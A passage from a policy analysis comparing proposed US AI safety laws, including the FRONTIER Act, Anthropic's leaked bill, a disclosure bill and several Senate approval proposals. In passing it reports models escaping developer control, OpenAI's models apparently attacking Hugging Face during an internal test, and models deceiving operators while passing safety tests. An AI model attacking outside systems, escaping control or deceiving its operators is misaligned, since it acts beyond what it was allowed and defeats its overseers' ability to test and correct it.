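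The FRONTIER Act's most ambitious provision would let CAISI require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This provision conflicts with innovation more clearly than anything else in these proposals, because its purpose would be to slow progress. Supporters would answer that a model that designs its own successor could advance too quickly for any of the bill's tests to keep up. The case for the limit depends on how near that danger is, and limiting only American companies would be harder to defend if Chinese developers were close behind.

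Most of the duties would not begin for 18 months, though the emergency power would start almost immediately. Neil Chilson counted six frontier releases in three months, a rate that would mean about 36 over those 18 months.

### What developers, safety groups and critics want

The July version of the FRONTIER Act resembles OpenAI's 2026 framework, which combines the states' rules with preemption of state law. The November version imposes the duties on OpenAI without preempting state law.

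Anthropic wrote its own bill, which leaked in October. It would let the government block a model that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge first, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026).

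Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. That is plausible, since in June officials took two models offline with a letter and without a judge's approval. But the June directive is also a good reason to involve a judge. Courts can issue temporary orders within hours, so requiring approval need not cause a dangerous delay if the government has its evidence ready. The greater weakness is that a bill with weak testing would leave officials with little evidence to show a court. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

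Neely adds that companies tend to propose standards they can meet. That is a reason to be suspicious of OpenAI's plan too, but it doesn't show that either proposal is wrong. California already uses the 50-casualty threshold, for instance.

Most safety groups welcomed the July bill. Bullock, who had thought the June draft would do net harm, called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, was more reserved and wrote that important issues remained. Both comments come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which leaves out opponents. Bullock's change of mind is still meaningful, because the sponsors had fixed much of what he objected to.

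Some people who usually worry about regulation also liked the bill. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors technological progress, praised it for concentrating on a handful of companies and leaving "the rest of the ecosystem alone". He expects IVOs to adapt faster than fixed rules could. He may be right about testing methods, but the standard IVOs would apply is so vague that they could apply it inconsistently.

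Critics of regulation have better arguments against this bill than against SB 53. The minimum requirements for frameworks could become the kind of government rules on reducing risk that Ball opposes. Adam Thierer's complaint about "de facto licensing" also has some merit, because a large developer could not operate a frontier model without filing a statement and paying a fee. As in New York, officials could not reject the statement on the grounds that a model was dangerous. But an Under Secretary with power over frameworks, IVOs and fees could put heavy informal pressure on a company, as the administration's "voluntary" reviews already do. Public rules and deadlines would at least make that pressure easier to see and challenge.

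### Prospects after the midterm elections

The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. Unless Congress passes it in the next few weeks, it will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes a federal limit on state AI rules much less likely. The November revision and the SAFE AI Act both let states set stricter rules. But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September, Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that would create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and preempt state AI laws.

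Democrats still cannot pass a law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto them. Jung argued in June that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise even with Republicans controlling the whole federal government. After the elections, safety rules require one too. Trahan is still talking with Obernolte, who has not joined her revision, and Maloy is the only Republican supporting the SAFE AI Act.

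Republicans wanted preemption more than anything else in the original bargain, so Democrats may have to offer some of it back. A reasonable compromise would be the July clause, changed so that each state rule lapses only when its federal replacement takes effect. Companies would remain under some safety duties throughout the transition and would face a single rule on subjects where the states already agree. States would lose the freedom to improve those rules, which is a serious loss because California discovered over the summer how badly it had defined an incident.

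The audits may be less controversial. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. If companies have to do that anyway, the auditing sections of the FRONTIER Act would add less to their costs. Trump is more likely to object to the floor, since his December 2025 order asked Congress for a national standard that overrides state laws.

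## Federal bills at the two extremes: disclosure only and approval before release

The FRONTIER Act would let a company release a model without permission but let the Commerce Department suspend it in an emergency. A milder House bill from March 2026 would only require companies to publish information about their models, while several stricter Senate proposals would let officials block a model before its public release. Read literally, however, two of those Senate proposals would not require a developer to wait for the government's decision before releasing a model.

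### What the disclosure bill would require

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), a U.S. House bill, would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a year to write disclosure rules, which would apply 90 days later. Its sponsors are Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, who later proposed the much stricter SAFE AI Act, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

Companies would have to summarize where their training data came from and how they collected it, and say whether they keep what users type into the model. They would also have to describe the model's intended uses, its foreseeable limits and risks, and how they monitor and respond to harmful incidents. Finally, they would have to disclose the computing power used to train and run the model. This would help any regulator that uses a compute threshold, since outsiders often have to guess these figures.

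Under the bill, a company would also report how its model scores on standard tests and what precautions it takes in twelve areas. The state frontier laws also cover some of these areas, such as biological weapons and hacking, but not others, such as medical questions, hiring, loans and elections. A hospital choosing between two models would therefore learn more from these disclosures than from a report under California's SB 53. However, the company could run the tests itself, and the bill sets no minimum score, so a model that gave bad medical advice could stay on sale as long as the company reported the results honestly.

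Compliance should be fairly cheap for a large developer because the FTC would have to let companies use a model card they already publish. The FTC would also collect the disclosures on one website in a machine-readable format. It could seek its usual civil penalties for breaking a trade rule, currently a little over $50,000 per violation. The bill does not override state law.

### Whom the bill covers

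H.R. 8094 covers a company that offers a foundation model, or services based on one, if the model meets any of four conditions:

- It performs well at tasks that could seriously threaten security, public health, consumers or civil rights, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users, including people who use it through other companies' products.
- People download it more than 10 million times a month.
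- Its training used more than 10^26 operations.

The user test would cover a popular model that falls below compute thresholds. The risk test is much vaguer, and a developer could disagree in good faith with the FTC about whether a model meets it. The bill lets the FTC update the number of "monthly output instances" for this test, but the test contains no such number, so the clause is probably left over from an earlier draft.

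H.R. 8094 has no revenue threshold, so the ten-person firm that sells hospital software built on a popular model seems to be covered, because it provides services from a model with more than 10 million users. State frontier laws do not apply to such a firm. Its duties under the bill would be light, since it could link to the original developer's disclosures and describe only its own significant changes. Small and new businesses would also get a template, help from an FTC expert and three months without penalties. Even so, thousands of firms might need to find out whether they were covered, and it would be simpler to exempt any firm that had not trained a large model itself.

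The bill exempts "fully open-source" models but does not define them. An open-weight model whose developer keeps the training data secret is probably not fully open, and the download test would make little sense if such models were exempt. A developer that publishes its data and code has already disclosed much of what the bill would require, but not necessarily the model's risks.

### The trade-secret objection

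California's SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, but H.R. 8094 lists only security, public safety and compliance with federal law as reasons for a redaction. A developer could reasonably object that its choice of training data is one of its most valuable secrets. If the developer found that a certain mixture of textbooks and computer code made a model much better at mathematics, a rival could copy the disclosed mixture without paying for the experiments.

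The bill's supporters can reply that it asks for a summary of sources and a "broad description" of the data, so a company could disclose that it used licensed textbooks and public code without revealing the proportions or how it filtered them. The FTC could also collect sensitive details privately, and existing law limits its ability to publish trade secrets.

This is a good answer if the FTC writes sensible rules, but the summary must be "sufficiently detailed", so a future commission could demand much more. Congress could protect trade secrets by adding them to the permitted redactions. It could also require companies to give the FTC the full version, because otherwise a company could call almost anything about its data a secret.

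### Proposals that would let officials stop a model

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a short outline of a licensing system in September 2023. In December 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) with two Democrats, another Republican and an independent. The bill died when that Congress ended about two weeks later. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. In September 2026, Senate leaders were negotiating a fourth proposal.

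| | Hawley–Blumenthal outline, 2023 | S. 5616, 2024 | AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Senate draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Over 10^26 operations, for general-purpose models or ones built for fields such as biology or hacking | Over 10^26 operations | The most advanced models |
| Test | Adequate programs for risk, testing, data and incidents | Enough protection against weapons and cyber risks | Taking part in federal testing and handing over requested material | Reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe |
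| Who decides | A new independent body | An under secretary of commerce | The Energy Department | The federal government, with challenges in court |
| Time limit | None | 90 days | None for completing the tests | Undecided |
| Penalty | Unspecified, but injured people could sue | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a banned model | At least $1 million a day | Undecided |

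The 2023 outline is the only one of the four that clearly describes a license. Its conditions mostly concern how a company manages risk, so one license might have covered the release of several models, but the outline doesn't specify whether it would.

The 2025 bill would bar a developer from releasing a model unless the developer took part in the Energy Department's program and handed over what officials requested, which might include the model's weights and training data. But the bill is weaker than its reputation as a testing law suggests, because it sets no score that a model must reach. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently release its model even if the results were alarming. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

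S. 5616 would let the under secretary ban a model whose developer had not sufficiently reduced its chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The under secretary would design an evaluation for these risks, and developers would run it and submit the results. The developer of a banned model would get an explanation and could ask for a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary.

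The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 deals with turning models off rather than approving them. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* mentions kill switches among the subjects of bills waiting in committee. In general, a shutdown power has a large advantage over licensing because it doesn't delay harmless models unless officials misuse it, but it only helps once someone has noticed the danger.

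### The Senate draft and its status in December

The 2026 negotiations involved Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week.

The Senate draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). States could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as a model that helps someone design a nuclear or biological weapon.

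Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. This would make the duty of care much more useful than one enforced only through lawsuits, because officials could act before anyone was hurt. But nobody had publicly explained what "reasonable" meant. A developer would face the same uncertainty as under SB 1047, and officials might also block its model.

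President Trump responded that existing law gave the government adequate tools, which suggested he would not sign the bill. By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. The three senators do not appear to have introduced a bill by early December. Hawley and Blumenthal had also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

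Democrats take over the Senate in January, so the next draft will probably look different. Maria Cantwell, who may return as chair of the Commerce Committee, did not help negotiate Thune's bill. Her framework would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology set safety standards for frontier models. Government and private testers would check the models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). An aide suggested that national security experts test for weapons risks and private testers for deception and escapes. The framework does not settle the penalties and has no bill text.

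Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for a plan on "day one". He suggested that Congress consider banning AI systems from improving themselves without human control, but he did not call for licensing every frontier model. Bernie Sanders goes furthest and wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

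### One model under two bills

Suppose a company with $1 billion in revenue finishes a closed, general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The company's own tests show that the model could give a novice useful help with a dangerous virus if someone got past its safeguards.

Under H.R. 8094, the company would add the required facts to its model card while it finished training. It would report the virus result but could redact details that might help a terrorist. It could then release the model the same day without improving the safeguards.

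Under S. 5616, the company would first have to run the government's evaluation. The schedule below assumes that the evaluation takes two weeks, that officials need another week to accept the company's notice, and that they use all the time the bill allows.

| Day | What happens under S. 5616 |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company finishes the model |
| 14 | It submits the evaluation results |
| 21 | Officials accept the notice, which starts the 90 days |
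| 111 | The review ends |
| 116 | The company learns the result |
| 146 | If officials banned the model, the company has added safeguards and asks for a second review |
| 236 | The second review ends |
| 241 | The company learns the second result |

In the earlier example, each month of delay cost a company of this size $25 million in revenue. At that rate, waiting until day 116 for approval would cost it about $95 million, and waiting until day 241 would cost about $198 million. Complying with a disclosure law cost it $5 million a year.

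But S. 5616 does not expressly make the company wait. It prohibits releasing a model that officials have banned, but not one they are still reviewing, so the company could arguably launch on day 14. The commerce secretary could probably prevent this with a regulation requiring notice four months before release. If the secretary did not, and the company published the weights on day 14, a ban on day 116 would be almost useless.

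The company might not know whether officials were reviewing its model, because S. 5616 makes reviews optional and does not require officials to say when they decide not to conduct one. A careful company might therefore wait three months even if no review was under way.

### Whether irreversible harm justifies approval

The virus example best shows the case for approval. Under a disclosure law, the public would learn about the danger on the same day that terrorists got access to the model, and a fine or lawsuit after a pandemic would come too late. Hickenlooper warns in his letter of consequences "both profound and irreversible", and a rule that works only afterward is inadequate for consequences like these.

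This argument is strongest for open-weight models, since their developers cannot recall them. It also applies to closed models, because their developers can't take back instructions that someone has already copied. S. 5616 would cover open-weight models because it counts open release as deployment, while H.R. 8094 exempts fully open models.

Approval before release would also miss some dangers. S. 5616 applies when a developer gives outsiders access to a model, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The bill's requirements for stronger cybersecurity and red-teaming during development might have helped, but a ban on release would have come too late. To prevent such escapes, a rule would have to cover internal use, as the SAFE AI Act draft does.

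### Delay, new firms and political discretion

Most of the cost of an approval system would probably come from delaying harmless models rather than wrongly banning them. Suppose developers finish 24 frontier models a year, as Chilson's count implies, and one is dangerous. Suppose also that the government's test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly fails 10% of harmless ones. If every developer loses as much as the company above, the first round of reviews costs them about $2.3 billion a year. The two or so harmless models that fail wait another 125 days for a second review, which adds about $240 million.

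The numbers are invented, and developers' lost revenue is not the same as a loss to society, since customers can keep using older models. But the calculation suggests that shortening reviews for models that are clearly not dangerous would save more than making the test slightly more accurate. For example, officials could approve a model within a week if it did no better than its predecessor on the weapons and hacking tests.

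Waiting for a review is harder on a startup with no earlier product to sell than on a market leader, which can keep selling last year's model. A startup that spends $200 million a year would spend about $64 million during a 116-day wait, with no sales. Neither S. 5616 nor the 2025 bill exempts developers with little revenue, although S. 5616 states that new requirements should not "bar new entrants".

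S. 5616's definition of a developer is a worse problem for small firms because it includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, with no minimum amount of computing or spending. A software firm that spends $50,000 adapting a frontier model for hospitals would seem to need the same evaluation as the original developer before selling the adapted model. SB 1047 avoided this with its $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, and any approval bill would need something similar.

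The objection that reviews would be open to political discretion has become more serious since the events of June 2026. Under S. 5616, a presidential appointee would choose which models to review, and appeals would go to the commerce secretary, the official who restricted Anthropic's models. An administration could review one company's models for the full 90 days and let a friendlier company release at once. The bill does require a standard scoring guide and an explanation to the company for each ban, which would make unfair treatment easier to prove. The Senate draft's right to challenge a decision in federal court is a better protection, though a company that wins after six months would still have had its release delayed by that long.

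An approval system depends on the quality of its tests. S. 5616 limits its evaluation to weapons and cyber risks, so a model that deceived its operators but gave no dangerous help might pass. The bill would also compare what people could do with a model to what they could do without any covered frontier model. A new model could therefore fail for giving help that people can already get from a rival's approved model, even if banning it would make nobody safer.

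Better testing would reduce these mistakes, but it would require staff. The bill would authorize $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. With about six models under review at a time, each would get roughly eight of these specialists. They might manage a focused test for biological weapons, but they could hardly establish in 90 days that a general-purpose model is safe. A review limited to a few severe dangers, with automatic approval if officials missed a 30-day deadline, would be easier to defend than one meant to certify safety.
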